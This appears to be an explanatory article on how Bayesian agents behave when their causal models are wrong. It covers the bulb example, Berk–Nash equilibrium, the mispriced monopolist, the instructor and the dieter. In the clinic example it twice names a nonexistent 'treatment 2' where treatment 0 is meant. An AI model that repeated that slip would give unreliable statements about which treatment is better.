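# How Bayesian learning agents perform when their causal model of the environment is wrong

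## What is a Bayesian agent with a causal model, and how can its model be wrong?

A Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to several models of its environment, updates them by Bayes' rule as it makes observations, and uses them to choose its actions. Statisticians, economists and computer scientists study such agents, mostly through mathematics and simulation. Many of these agents use a causal model, which describes which variables influence which others, because the agent has to predict the effects of its actions. Theorems that guarantee good performance usually assume that one of the agent's models is true. In practice, causal models tend to be partly wrong. For example, a model may leave out an influence or describe a system that has since changed. How badly the agent performs depends on the kind of error and the data its actions produce.

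### The learning loop

The agent starts with a set of models and a prior, which is the probability it gives each model before any data. It takes an action, and the environment returns an outcome. The agent then multiplies each model's probability by the probability which that model had assigned to the outcome, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. These new probabilities are the posterior, and they serve as the prior for the next round. After t rounds the probability of a model m is proportional to

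prior(m) × P(o₁ | m, a₁) × P(o₂ | m, a₁, o₁, a₂) × … × P(oₜ | m, everything before oₜ)

where a stands for an action and o for an outcome. No factor in the product scores the actions themselves. Ortega and Braun (2013), in *Generalized Thompson sampling for sequential decision-making and causal inference*, give the reason: an observation can surprise the agent and so teach it something, whereas its own choice cannot. Their earlier paper, *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions* (2009), derives the formula by treating every past action as a change that the agent imposed from outside.

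Ortega and Braun give the example of a device with a green bulb and a red bulb that tend to be on together, and a switch for each. The agent gives a probability of 1/2 to each of two models, one in which green causes red and one in which red causes green. In both models, the causal bulb is on half the time, and the other bulb matches it with probability 3/4.

Suppose the agent only watches, and sees both bulbs lit. Each model gave that event a probability of 1/2 × 3/4, so the posterior stays at 1/2. Now suppose the agent switches green on itself and red lights up. If green causes red, this had a probability of 3/4. If red causes green, the green switch does nothing to red, which is on half the time anyway. For "green causes red", Bayes' rule gives

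(3/4 × 1/2) / (3/4 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 3/5.

A second trial with the same result would raise the figure to 9/13, about 0.69. If red had stayed dark on the first trial, the figure would have dropped to 1/3. Watching alone could not have changed it, because the two models predict the same pattern of lights until somebody touches a switch.

A fully rational Bayesian agent would choose actions by averaging over all its models and all future observations, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of steps it looks ahead. Thompson sampling is a popular shortcut in which the agent draws one model at random from its posterior and takes the action that is best under that model. It therefore takes each action with the posterior probability that the action is best. William Thompson proposed the method in 1933 for drug trials, where it prevents a drug from being dropped permanently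 after unlucky early results. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the draws vary while the posterior is uncertain, so the agent explores without a separate instruction to do so.

Thompson sampling has weaknesses that are easy to confuse with the effects of a wrong model. Ortega and Braun describe an environment that gives a reward only after k correct actions in a row. The agent does not know which of two actions is correct, but the truth is among its models. An optimal agent tries one action k times and then knows the answer. An agent that redraws its model at every step keeps switching between the two and needs about 2ᵏ actions, or roughly a thousand instead of ten when k = 10.

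### Seeing and setting

A causal graph is a diagram of variables with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect and no loops. Take the chain X → Z → Y, where X is the dose of a drug, Z its level in the blood and Y the patient's recovery. The absence of an arrow from X to Y is a claim too: dose affects recovery only through the blood level. The graph splits the joint probability into one factor per variable, each conditional on that variable's direct causes:

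P(x, z, y) = P(x) · P(z | x) · P(y | z).

An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable from outside, which cuts the arrows into it and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. If a doctor fixes the blood level by infusion, the factor P(z | x) drops out, and P(x, y | do(Z = z)) = P(x) · P(y | z). Observing a high blood level is evidence of a high dose, but producing one by infusion gives no information about the dose. X is at the head of the chain and has no arrows into it, so observing X = x and setting it lead to the same prediction for Y.

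A hidden common cause of X and Y ends that agreement. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, give an example from a clinic with two treatments, 0 and 1. Age, scaled to run evenly from 0 to 1, affects both the doctors' choice and the outcome, and the agent cannot see it. The doctors give treatment 0 to patients with an age of 0.8 or more and treatment 1 to everyone else. Patients recover if their age is below 0.4 under treatment 0, or below 0.4 − Δ under treatment 1, where Δ is the harm that treatment 1 does. With Δ = 0.2 the rates are these:

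| Treatment | Recovery among patients whose doctors chose it | Recovery if every patient receives it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 40% |
| 1 | 25% | 20% |

Treatment 1 looks better in the records, although treatment 2 is better, because the doctors reserve treatment 2 for patients too old to recover under either. Age is a hidden cause of both treatment and recovery, which researchers draw as a two-headed arrow between X and Y. An agent that interprets the records using a graph without this arrow will prefer treatment 1. An agent that assigned treatments itself, ignoring age, would learn which is better after enough patients, because age would no longer affect who gets which treatment.

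### Fit and reward

Two quantities measure what a wrong model costs, and they need not move together.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how well a model fits. It is the expected log-likelihood lost per observation when a model Q is used in place of the truth P, or Σ P(o) · log(P(o)/Q(o)), summed over outcomes o. It is zero when the two distributions agree, positive when they differ, and infinite if Q rules out an outcome that can occur under P. With base-2 logarithms, it is the average number of extra bits needed to encode each observation using Q instead of P. Suppose that green causes red, but an agent's model says that red causes green. If the agent switches green on and predicts with this model, it loses 3/4 × log₂(3/2) + 1/4 × log₂(1/2), or about 0.19 bits per trial, but it loses nothing if it only watches. Fit therefore depends on the agent's actions, and the best-fitting model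 in a set is the one with the smallest KL divergence from the truth on the data those actions produce. Under suitable conditions, the agent's beliefs concentrate on that model even if it is false.

Regret is the reward that an agent gives up compared with always taking the best action. *A Bit Better?* (2021), a paper on bandit problems (repeated choices among options with unknown payoffs), defines it as the expected value of Σ (R* − Rₜ), where R* is the reward of the best action in a round and Rₜ is the reward that the agent received. In the clinic, an agent stuck on treatment 1 loses 0.2 recoveries per patient, so its regret rises by 20 with every hundred patients. If an agent learns the better treatment, its regret grows more slowly than the number of patients, so its average loss per patient shrinks towards zero.

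An agent whose model put the two recovery rates at 90% and 70% would fit the clinic's data badly, but it would choose treatment 0 every time and have no regret. The false bulb model fits passive data perfectly, but anyone who uses it to turn on one bulb by way of the other will choose the wrong switch.

### When none of the models is true

A learning problem is realizable when the true environment is among the agent's models and has nonzero prior probability. An agent is misspecified when none of its models, at any parameter value, matches the environment.

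A poor prior is a much milder problem. In the bulb example, if green causes red and the agent gives that model a prior probability of one in a thousand, each trial with the green switch shifts the odds toward the model by 0.19 bits on average, so about 53 trials bring them to even. If the prior is exactly zero, no number of trials helps, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by another number and the result is still zero.

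*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives a general bound on how much worse the agent can predict than any model h in its set. Over the agent's whole life, its total log-likelihood falls short of h's by at most log(1/prior(h)), which is about ten bits for a prior of one in a thousand. Something similar holds for reward. *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2013) notes that Bayesian regret, which is regret averaged over environments drawn from a prior, is in one sense robust to a wrong prior. If the agent's prior gives every environment at least a tenth of its true probability, expected regret is at most ten times what the agent's own prior implies. This kind of bound doesn't apply if the agent's prior gives zero probability to an environment that can occur.

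The bound on log-likelihood holds even if every model in the set is false, so predictions still end up about as good as those of the best model in the set. But Demski and Garrabrant list other things that can go wrong without realizability: the posterior may swing between models forever, probabilities may be badly calibrated, estimates of averages may be arbitrarily far off, and the agent may fail to identify causal structure. Good predictions also do not guarantee good actions. They give the example of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent that weighs every computable environment. Its prediction loss is bounded without realizability, but the existing proofs that it acts well all assume realizability.

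Demski and Garrabrant argue that an agent inside its environment cannot expect to have the truth among its models. The agent is smaller than its environment, and a complete model of the environment would include a complete model of the agent. That part alone would be as large as the agent, so the agent cannot store even one fully accurate hypothesis, let alone a set of rival ones. Self-reference adds a problem that more memory would not solve. In their example, someone maps the final route of a road still under construction, but no map can be correct because the builders will see it and deliberately build a different route.

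AIXI has a version of this problem. It considers a very broad class of environments, but *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that this class excludes any environment containing another AIXI, so results that assume the true environment is in the class don't apply there. AIXI also assumes that the environment can't affect its decision procedure, according to *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In causal terms, its models have arrows from the world to the agent's observations, but none from the world to the procedure that turns those observations into actions.

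Realizability can fail because the environment is too large, even without self-reference. The "big world hypothesis" of Javed and Sutton, quoted in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), holds that in many decision problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment and can neither perceive the environment's full state nor represent the best action for every state. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues formalize a version of this idea in *The World Is Bigger!* (2025). They model the agent as a finite region of an unbounded computation, such as a patch of cells in Conway's Game of Life (a grid on which each cell changes according to its eight neighbours), and prove that the agent's capacity limits it however large the patch is.

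*How We Picture Bayesian Agents*, an essay on how such agents might store their beliefs, argues, however, that an agent can represent a world larger than its memory if the world has enough repeating structure, because a short program can describe an infinite structure. The argument from size therefore depends on how compressible the environment is, which is an empirical question. The argument from self-reference applies however compressible the environment is. A simulated agent need not face either problem, because a few equations can make up its whole environment. In Ortega and Braun's bulb simulations, the true model is one of the agent's two, so a researcher who wants to study misspecification in such a setting has to leave the true model out on purpose.

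### The kinds of error

For an agent that assumes the chain X → Z → Y, or a variant of it, the errors look like this:

| Error | What the agent assumes | What holds in the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Missing arrow | X affects Y only through Z | X also affects Y directly |
| Extra arrow | X also affects Y directly | X affects Y only through Z |
| Reversed arrow | Z causes Y | Y causes Z |
| Omitted common cause | Nothing hidden affects both X and Y | A hidden variable affects both |
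| Wrong assumption about change over time | The mechanisms stay fixed | The effect of Z on Y drifts or jumps |
| Assumed structure absent | The chain produces the outcomes | Some quite different process produces them |
| Pure noise | Some action improves Y | Y is random and no action affects it |

An extra arrow often leaves the problem realizable. If the agent can learn that the arrow's strength is zero, the true model is still in its set, though the agent needs data to find this out. The agent can't correct a missing arrow this way, because no parameter value restores an effect that the graph excludes. A reversed arrow can be impossible to detect from passive data, as in the bulb example.

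Errors about the causal graph and about change over time matter a good deal in causal Bayesian optimisation, which uses a probabilistic model shaped by the graph to search for the best intervention. *Causal Bayesian Optimization*, a survey by Huang, Le and colleagues (2026), separates ignorance from false confidence. A sound method with a correct graph can detect that passive data do not determine an effect, and it then starts from a vague prior. If the graph is wrong, the method may instead start from a precise estimate of the wrong quantity. The same can happen when a method carries knowledge from one time step to the next and the mechanisms shift in a way that its transfer rule does not cover.

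An agent's models can also describe structure that its environment lacks. *How We Picture Bayesian Agents* gives an extreme example, in which an agent whose models all describe the Game of Life is connected to a light sensor and a motor in an office. The agent would apply Bayes' rule correctly but predict badly. Its observations and actions would still match the sensor and the motor, but the hidden variables it uses to explain them, such as the cells of the grid, would correspond to nothing in the office. A different agent could still learn the office's regularities. Pure noise has no regularities to learn, and whether an agent facing it is misspecified depends on whether its models include one in which no action makes a difference. If they do, the agent can learn to stop looking for actions that help. Otherwise, its posterior must still sum to one over models in which some action helps,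 so it will keep favouring actions that do nothing.

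## Where do an agent's beliefs settle when none of its models is true?

An agent's posterior sums to one even when all of its models are wrong, so the agent must still assign probability to wrong models. In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk proved that if the agent only observes, and its observations are independent draws from the same distribution, the posterior concentrates on the model with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, or on the set of such models if several tie. Ghosh (2025), in *Robust Comparative Statics with Misspecified Bayesian Learning*, notes that this set does not depend on the prior.

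Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, sketch the reason for an agent with two models. Call their divergences from the truth K₁ and K₂. Each observation multiplies the odds on model 1 by the probability that model 1 gave it, divided by the probability that model 2 gave it. Over many observations the logarithm of that ratio averages K₂ − K₁, so after t observations the odds are roughly

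prior odds × exp(t × (K₂ − K₁)).

Any gap between the two divergences, however small, therefore grows into near certainty.

With infinitely many models, the result needs further conditions. In *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019) assume that the parameters fill a closed and bounded region, that outcome probabilities change continuously with the parameters, and that the prior gives some probability to every patch of the region. They also assume that no model rules out, or comes arbitrarily close to ruling out, an outcome that can occur.

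### A fair coin and two false models

Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent allows only two possibilities: heads has probability 0.6, or heads has probability 0.3. The divergences from the truth, in nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), are

- for 0.6: ½ ln(0.5/0.6) + ½ ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.020
- for 0.3: ½ ln(0.5/0.3) + ½ ln(0.5/0.7) ≈ 0.087

The gap is about 0.067 nats per toss. If the agent starts from even odds and sees 50 heads in 100 tosses, it ends with odds of about e^6.7, or nearly 800 to 1, in favour of 0.6. Luck still matters after 100 tosses, because each head doubles the odds and each tail multiplies them by 4/7. With 55 heads, the odds would be more than 400,000 to 1. With 44 or fewer, which happens about one time in seven, the agent would prefer 0.3. After 1,000 tosses, the chance that it prefers 0.3 is below one in a thousand.

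By then the agent is practically certain of something false. The odds measure only how much better 0.6 fits the data than 0.3, not how well 0.6 fits in absolute terms. If the agent's two models had been 0.5 and 0.3, the same 50 heads would have given odds of about 6,000 to 1 for the true value. Someone who saw only the two agents' posteriors could not tell which agent had a true model.

An agent's beliefs need not settle at all if two models are equally close to the truth. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) consider a fair coin and an agent that allows only 0.2 and 0.8 as the probability of heads. Each head multiplies the odds on 0.8 by four, and each tail divides them by four. If 100 tosses bring 55 heads, the odds on 0.8 are 4¹⁰, or about a million to one, even though 0.2 is just as accurate. More than a third of runs of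 100 tosses have at least 55 heads or at least 55 tails. As the tosses continue, the lead switches between heads and tails, so the agent keeps swinging from near certainty in one model to near certainty in the other.

Even without a tie, false models can slow learning. If the coin lands heads with probability 0.6, the agent's beliefs will eventually settle on the 0.8 model rather than the 0.2 model. But after 50 tosses there is still about one chance in ten that 0.2 fits the tosses at least as well. If 0.8 were the true value, that chance would be negligible.

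An agent's beliefs can converge without predicting accurately, and inaccurate predictions don't always lead to worse actions. The agent that settles on a 0.6 probability of heads has an expected log loss 0.020 nats per toss higher than if it knew the coin was fair. Whether it also loses money depends on the bets on offer. If it has to pick heads or tails at even stakes, it picks heads and loses nothing on average, since tails would do no better. If it is offered a ticket for 55 cents that pays a dollar on heads, it buys the ticket every time and loses five cents on average.

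### A good score and poor predictions

Berk's theorem describes a limit, and an agent may need a lot of data to get near it. Grünwald and van Ommen simulated a case in which a standard Bayesian method did badly before it got near the limit, although its models were wrong in only one respect.

The task was to predict a number Y from up to 50 other variables, or covariates. In the simulated environment,

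Y = 0.1 × (X₁ + X₂ + X₃ + X₄) + noise,

and the other 46 covariates were irrelevant. The agent averaged over 51 linear models, which used no covariates, the first one, the first two, and so on up to all 50. Every model assumed that the noise had the same variance everywhere. In the environment, a fair coin toss decided the kind of each data point. Half the points were ordinary, with noise of variance 1/20. The other half were "easy" points, at which every covariate and Y itself were exactly zero.

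The best-fitting model in the set had four covariates, the correct coefficients and a noise variance of 1/40, the average over the two kinds of point. It also had the smallest squared error possible, and its variance matched the size of its errors. The prior gave the four-covariate model a reasonable probability, and the easy points lay exactly on the line the agent was supposed to find, so one would expect the agent to do well.

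Over 30 runs, the posterior moved to models with far more covariates. Up to about 100 observations, the agent's expected squared error was about three times that of the best-fitting model. The agent was also overconfident, with larger errors than its posterior implied. It recovered with more data, but much more slowly when Grünwald and van Ommen allowed 100 covariates instead of 50. When they made the noise constant, so that the truth was among the models, the same method performed very well and the additional covariates made no visible difference. They take these results as strong evidence that an agent with unlimited covariates would never recover. They don't prove it for linear regression, though Grünwald and Langford had earlier proved a similar result for a more artificial classification problem.

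The posterior can favour poor predictors even though Bayes' rule rewards good prediction, because the rule measures prediction by log-likelihood, and the agent did well by that measure throughout. It predicted with a weighted average of its models, and the total log-likelihood of such an average, as explained earlier, stays close to that of the best single model. In this experiment, the expected shortfall after n observations is at most about 3 ln n nats plus a constant. For n = 100, the 3 ln n term is around 14 nats.

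A mixture of many bad models can imitate noise that is small in some places and large in others, which no single model in the set can do. At an easy point every covariate is zero, so each model predicts its intercept, whatever its other coefficients are, and their predictions can be close. Away from zero the predictions differ, so the mixture spreads out. This raises the mixture's log-likelihood, but its central prediction, which determines the squared error, gets worse because the extra coefficients are fitting noise.

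Grünwald and van Ommen call this "bad" misspecification. It requires a set of models whose averages can lie outside the set. Changing the distribution of the covariates did not change the results, but moving the easy points slightly away from zero made the effect smaller. Most other priors did not help, and the one from the regression literature that did stopped helping when they raised the share of easy points. Standard non-Bayesian methods for choosing the number of covariates, including cross-validation, also had severe problems on the same data, so Bayes' rule alone does not explain the failure. Giving each observation less weight in the update restored good predictions.

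They describe their design as "evilly chosen" and leave open whether real data often behave this way. A wrong assumption about noise can be harmless. Ghosh analyses an agent that wrongly assumes that shocks are normally distributed in a process where each value depends on the one before. In the steady state, the agent still learns the correct strength of that dependence.

### When the agent's actions produce the data

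Berk's theorem assumes that the data arrive regardless of what the agent does. For an agent that acts, how well a model fits can depend on the actions, as in the bulb example. Esponda and Pouzo handle this by weighting the divergence by how often the agent takes each action:

K(σ, θ) = Σ σ(x) × D(x, θ), summed over actions x,

where σ(x) is the probability that the agent takes action x, and D(x, θ) is the KL divergence of model θ from the truth for the outcomes of x. Actions that the agent never takes have zero weight. It can therefore believe anything about them that its models allow.

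A Berk–Nash equilibrium is a strategy σ together with a belief, such that

1. every action that σ uses is optimal given the belief, and
2. the belief puts all its probability on models that minimise K(σ, θ).

The definition also covers games with several players. It reduces to Nash equilibrium if the players' models include the truth and the data always identify one distribution of outcomes, even for actions that nobody takes.

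Esponda and Pouzo illustrate it with a monopolist that can charge a price of 2 or 10 and has no costs. On average it sells 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high price, with random variation of standard deviation 1. The low price is much better, since it brings in 68 on average against 20. The monopolist believes that average demand is a straight line, a − bx, where x is the price. The line through the two true points is 42 − 4x, but the monopolist only considers values of a between 33 and 40 and values of b between 3 and 3.5. What it comes to believe depends on what it charges:

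| Prices charged | Best-fitting demand line | Expected revenue at price 2 | Expected revenue at price 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2 | 40 − 3x | 68 | 100 |
| Always 10 | Several, such as 37 − 3.5x | 60 | 20 |
| 2 in 35 rounds out of 36, otherwise 10 | 40 − (10/3)x | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| (True demand) | 42 − 4x | 68 | 20 |

If the monopolist always charges 2, it finds a line that predicts its sales perfectly, but that line implies it should charge 10. If it always charges 10, every line that fits implies it should charge 2. Neither price alone can be an equilibrium. The only equilibrium is the mixture in the third row, where the monopolist expects the same revenue from both prices and so has no reason to prefer one.

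In this equilibrium the monopolist is certain of a demand line that is wrong at both prices. It expects to sell 33.3 units at the low price but sells 34, and it expects to sell 6.7 at the high price but sells 2. Yet its average revenue is 66.7, exactly as it expects. The errors in expected revenue always cancel out at the slope that minimises the divergence, unless that slope is at the edge of its allowed range. A monopolist that checked only its total revenue would therefore find nothing wrong. The mistake costs it about 1.3 per round, or 2% of what it could earn.

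Esponda and Pouzo prove that every game with finitely many actions and outcomes has at least one such equilibrium, under conditions much like those for Berk's theorem. They also prove that if behaviour settles down, it settles at an equilibrium. (For this they add small random shocks to the payoffs, which let an agent's behaviour vary smoothly with its beliefs.)

Their example shows why it matters that models do not rule out possible outcomes. An agent chooses between actions A and B, which succeed with probability 1/4 and 3/4, respectively. It has two models. In the first, A never succeeds and B succeeds with probability 3/4. In the second, both succeed with probability 1/4. The payoffs make A the best action under the first model and B the best under the second. Once A succeeds, the probability of the first model falls to zero permanently. The agent then takes B forever and remains certain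 that B succeeds with probability 1/4, even though the true probability is 3/4, as in the model it discarded.

### Settling and cycling

An agent's behaviour may never settle, even when we know where it would have to settle if it did. In 1991 the economist Yaw Nyarko gave an example of a seller with a wrong demand model whose actions never converge. This can happen with the monopolist because each price, if charged for long enough, produces data that favour the other.

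Esponda and colleagues made progress on such cases by tracking the frequency of each action, meaning the share of rounds so far in which the agent has taken it. They extend Berk's result to an agent whose behaviour may never settle, showing that after many rounds its posterior is concentrated on models that fit nearly as well as possible given the action frequencies so far. Since the agent's beliefs determine its next action, the current frequencies affect how the frequencies change, and a kind of differential equation describes that change.

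In one example, the agent's causal model lacks the arrow from its action to the outcome. The outcome, which is either 0 or 1, is 1 with probability 3/4 under action x₁ and 1/4 under action x₂, but the agent believes that this probability is some fixed θ whatever it does. Action x₁ gives a reward of 1 if the outcome is 0, and x₂ gives a reward of 1 if the outcome is 1. Taking x₁ produces many ones, which makes x₂ look better, and taking x₂ produces many zeros, which makes x₁ look better. The agent never stops switching, but the share of the time it takes each action converges to one half, and its belief converges to θ = 1/2.

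This agent expects to be paid in half of all rounds but is paid in only a quarter of them, no matter how long it continues. It has no regret, because both actions pay with probability 1/4 and correct predictions would not have earned it more. Its actions never settle, even though its beliefs converge.

With three actions, even the frequencies can fail to converge. Esponda and colleagues construct an agent that again ignores the effect of its actions. When its data come mostly from one action, it prefers the next one in a fixed cycle. Taking each action a third of the time is an equilibrium, but any small deviation from it grows, and the frequencies end up going around a fixed loop forever. Each lap takes longer than the last by a roughly constant factor, because each new action changes the frequencies less and less. The agent's beliefs cycle along with the frequencies, so at any late time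 it is nearly certain of one model, but it keeps switching models.

Beliefs can cycle like this only if the models differ in more than one dimension. Esponda and colleagues prove that the agent's beliefs converge if its models differ in a single number between 0 and 1, each mixture of actions has a unique best-fitting model, only finitely many models can be equilibrium beliefs, and the divergence meets a technical condition on its shape. The agent's actions also converge, apart from exceptional cases, if beliefs and actions reinforce each other. Their example is a buyer who doesn't realise that a higher price attracts better goods. When the buyer offers more, it gets better goods, so it thinks such goods are worth more and raises its offer again.

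Reinforcement can produce several possible end points, and the prior then helps determine which one an agent reaches. In Berk's setting, where the agent only watches, any prior that covers the whole set of models leads to the same best-fitting ones. But two agents that act, with the same false models in the same environment, can become certain of different things because their early beliefs led them to collect different data.

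### From settled beliefs to good or bad actions

Whether a false belief leads to good actions depends on which part of the belief the agent uses to decide. Esponda and Pouzo compare two people who choose how hard to work under a progressive income tax, where the rate on an extra dollar is higher than the average rate. Both wrongly think the rate on an extra dollar is the same at every income.

One person assumes that tax is a fixed share of income, and her belief settles on the average rate. If she pays a quarter of her income in tax but half of each extra dollar, she will think she keeps 75 cents of the next dollar when she keeps 50, so she will work too much. The other person assumes that tax is a fixed amount plus a constant share of income. If the random part of her income follows a normal distribution, her belief about that share settles on the true rate on an extra dollar, averaged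 over the incomes she actually earns. Her effort is then optimal even though she is wrong about the tax schedule, because this rate is the only feature of the schedule that affects how hard she should work.

In another of their examples, more experience never corrects a harmful mistake. An instructor sees a student perform, praises or criticises the student, and sees a second performance. The two performances are independent draws from the same distribution, so the feedback has no effect. The instructor believes the second performance equals the first plus an effect of the feedback plus noise. If she criticises every below-average performance and praises every above-average one, the students she criticises improve by about 0.8 standard deviations on average and those she praises get worse by the same amount, because extreme performances tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

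She eventually concludes that criticism helps and praise harms. She therefore criticises some students who did well, although insincere feedback damages her reputation and gains her nothing. The smaller that damage is, the more good performances she criticises, and as it shrinks to zero she ends up criticising everyone.

The instructor is misled by her assumption that the first performance carries over in full to the second. Her model also contains an arrow from feedback to performance that does not exist in the environment, but that arrow does not cause her error. Esponda and Pouzo point out that if she estimated from the data how much carries over, she would learn that nothing does and that her feedback has no effect.

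## How does a wrong causal graph mislead decisions?

An agent with a wrong causal graph can misjudge the effects of its actions even when its data are perfect. *Bayesian Networks and Boundedly Rational Expectations* (Spiegler, 2016) isolates this error in a model where the agent has accurate long-run data on several variables, including the action that earlier decision makers took. The agent uses the data to estimate the strength of each arrow in its causal graph of these variables, then works out what each action would do. It never changes which arrows the graph contains or where they point.

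Let p be the true long-run distribution. The agent replaces it with

q(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁ | causes of x₁) × p(x₂ | causes of x₂) × … × p(xₙ | causes of xₙ)

where "causes of xᵢ" means the variables with arrows into xᵢ in the agent's graph. Every factor on the right comes straight from the data and is correct. If the variables really have the independences that the graph implies, the product is correct too. Otherwise q distorts p, because at least one factor leaves out a variable that matters.

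A Bayesian agent ends up with the same beliefs if all its models share one graph and differ only in the strengths of the arrows. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) explains that when each variable has finitely many values, the agent can estimate every factor by counting cases. A common type of prior then works like imaginary cases added to the real ones, so it matters less as real cases accumulate. *Behavioral Causal Inference* (2023) notes that Spiegler's framework falls under the more general concept of Berk–Nash equilibrium.

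### The dieter's dilemma

*Economic Implications of False Causal Attribution* (Spiegler, 2017), a set of lecture slides, gives the example of a dieter who can take a supplement. In each period she is healthy with probability 1/2, whatever she does. A chemical in her blood is abnormal only if she is unhealthy and has not taken the supplement. The true graph is supplement → chemical ← health, but she mistakes the symptom for a cause and believes supplement → chemical → health. Good health is worth 1 to her and the supplement costs k, so she would do best never to take it.

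Suppose she takes it in a share α of periods. To estimate its effect, she first looks at how the chemical depends on the supplement. The level is normal with probability 1 if she takes the supplement and 1/2 if she doesn't. She then looks at how health depends on the chemical. She is never healthy when the level is abnormal. When it is normal, she is healthy with probability

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5α) = 1/(1 + α),

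because normal levels occur in all the healthy periods, which are half of the total, and in the unhealthy periods when she took the supplement, which are another 0.5α. All of these estimates are correct. But when she chains them together, she concludes that the supplement raises her chance of good health from 0.5/(1 + α) to 1/(1 + α). She perceives a gain of 0.5/(1 + α), and the true gain is 0.

Her own habits affect the size of this illusion. If she hardly ever takes the supplement, a normal level is almost a sure sign of good health, and the perceived gain is close to 0.5. The more often she takes it, the more unhealthy periods have normal levels, and the perceived gain falls towards 0.25. Spiegler therefore looks for a "personal equilibrium", which is a frequency of taking the supplement that is optimal given the beliefs it produces. (He assumes that she occasionally takes the other action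 by accident. Without such accidents, a dieter who always took the supplement would have no data on abnormal levels.)

If the supplement costs 0.4, she is indifferent when 0.5/(1 + α) = 0.4, which gives α = 1/4. She takes it a quarter of the time and loses 0.4 × 1/4 = 0.1 per period.

| | Chance of good health she expects | True chance | Payoff she expects | True average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
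| With the supplement | 80% | 50% | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Without it | 40% | 50% | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Average over all periods | 50% | 50% | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Like the monopolist with the wrong demand line, she would find nothing wrong if she checked only her average payoff. She never takes the supplement when its cost k is above 0.5, and always takes it when k is below 0.25. In between, she loses 0.5 − k per period, so her loss shrinks as the supplement gets more expensive.

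Her records contain evidence against her graph. When the chemical level was normal, she was healthy in half of the periods with the supplement and all of the periods without it, but her graph implies no difference. At a cost of 0.4, ignoring this difference lowers the log-likelihood by about 0.2 bits per period. She never corrects her graph, because she assigns zero probability to the true one.

She would also avoid the mistake if she ignored the chemical and compared her health with and without the supplement. Spiegler points out that the simpler graph supplement → health gives the right answer with long-run data, though a small sample could show a difference by chance. He suggests that someone might still reason through the chemical because a causal story directs attention to some correlations and away from others, or because data on the direct comparison may be hard to get, so they have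 to use the chemical as a proxy for health.

Spiegler (2014), a working paper with the same title as the 2016 article, describes a government that makes the same mistake. Growth is high or low with equal probability, whatever the government does, and public debt is high only if growth is low and the government has spent freely. The government believes that high debt causes low growth. Austerity keeps debt down but does nothing for growth, and the government must give up social programmes that it values. Austerity therefore plays the same role as the supplement, and the arithmetic is identical. If the programmes are worth 0.4, the government chooses austerity a quarter of the time.

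An agent's behaviour doesn't always affect its estimates in this way. For the graphs that *On the Behavioral Consequences of Reverse Causality* (2021) analyses, the best action under the agent's beliefs does not depend on what it usually does, so the equilibrium concept is unnecessary.

### Right on average, wrong about the effect

Spiegler (2019), in *Can Agents with Causal Misperceptions Be Systematically Fooled?*, examines an agent that observes one variable and uses its fitted graph to forecast the others. Individual forecasts may be wrong, but he proves that over many occasions the errors cancel out for every variable and every true distribution if and only if the agent's graph is perfect. A graph is perfect if any two direct causes of the same variable have an arrow between them. A perfect graph can still be incorrect. For example, a graph with no arrows is perfect even if the variables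 affect one another.

One direction of the proof is short. Under a perfect graph, the agent's beliefs about each variable taken singly are correct, so q(a) = p(a) and q(h) = p(h). If the agent observes a and forecasts h, its average forecast comes from

Σ p(a) × q(h | a) = Σ q(a) × q(h | a) = q(h) = p(h), summed over the values of a.

The dieter's graph is perfect because no variable in it has two direct causes. The true graph is not perfect, because the supplement and health both affect the chemical and have no arrow between them, but someone who believed it would still make no errors because it is true. At a cost of 0.4, the dieter expects good health with probability 0.8 in a quarter of periods and 0.4 in the rest, which averages to the correct 0.5. Her estimate of the supplement's effect is the difference between those two forecasts, which the theorem does not guarantee to be correct.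 Testing whether her forecasts are right on average would therefore miss the error in that estimate, which is the only error that affects her decision.

With an imperfect graph, even the agent's average forecast can be wrong. Spiegler gives an abstract example, which can be pictured as two switches, a lamp and a bell. The switches are always in the same position, and both are on half the time. The lamp is lit if at least one switch is on. The bell rings if the lamp is lit and the right switch is on, so it rings half the time. The agent knows how the lamp and the bell work but thinks the switches are independent. When it sees the lamp lit, it considers three cases equally likely: only the left switch is on, only the right switch is on, or both are on. The bell rings in two of these cases, so the agent forecasts a 2/3 chance that it rings. When the lamp is dark, the agent correctly forecasts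 0. Since the lamp is lit half the time, the average forecast is 1/3, below the true frequency of 1/2.

Someone else can exploit this kind of error. In Spiegler's application to monetary policy, the public thinks the central bank's action and output are unrelated causes of inflation. In fact, output rises when inflation is higher than the public expected. The public's graph is imperfect, and the bank has a strategy that makes the public underestimate inflation on average, which raises output. If the public believed that the bank's action affects inflation and inflation affects output, its graph would be a perfect chain and the bank couldn't do this. The result also depends on the distribution of the variables, since average forecasts are unbiased under any graph if the variables are jointly normal.

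### Which errors in the graph matter

To predict passive data, an agent needs only a graph that implies the same independences as the true one. The two bulb models, for example, fit passive data equally well. The agent needs the true graph to predict the effect of every possible intervention. But an agent usually controls few variables, and few outcomes affect its utility, so many errors in its graph do not make its decisions worse.

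Ambuehl and colleagues describe a condition that Spiegler proved in 2016 for an agent that sets one variable and observes nothing beforehand. The agent's graph gives the right effects, whatever the true distribution, if and only if the action and all the outcomes the agent cares about form a group in which every pair of variables is joined by an arrow and no arrow enters from outside. The group must have this structure either in the agent's graph or in another graph with the same independences.

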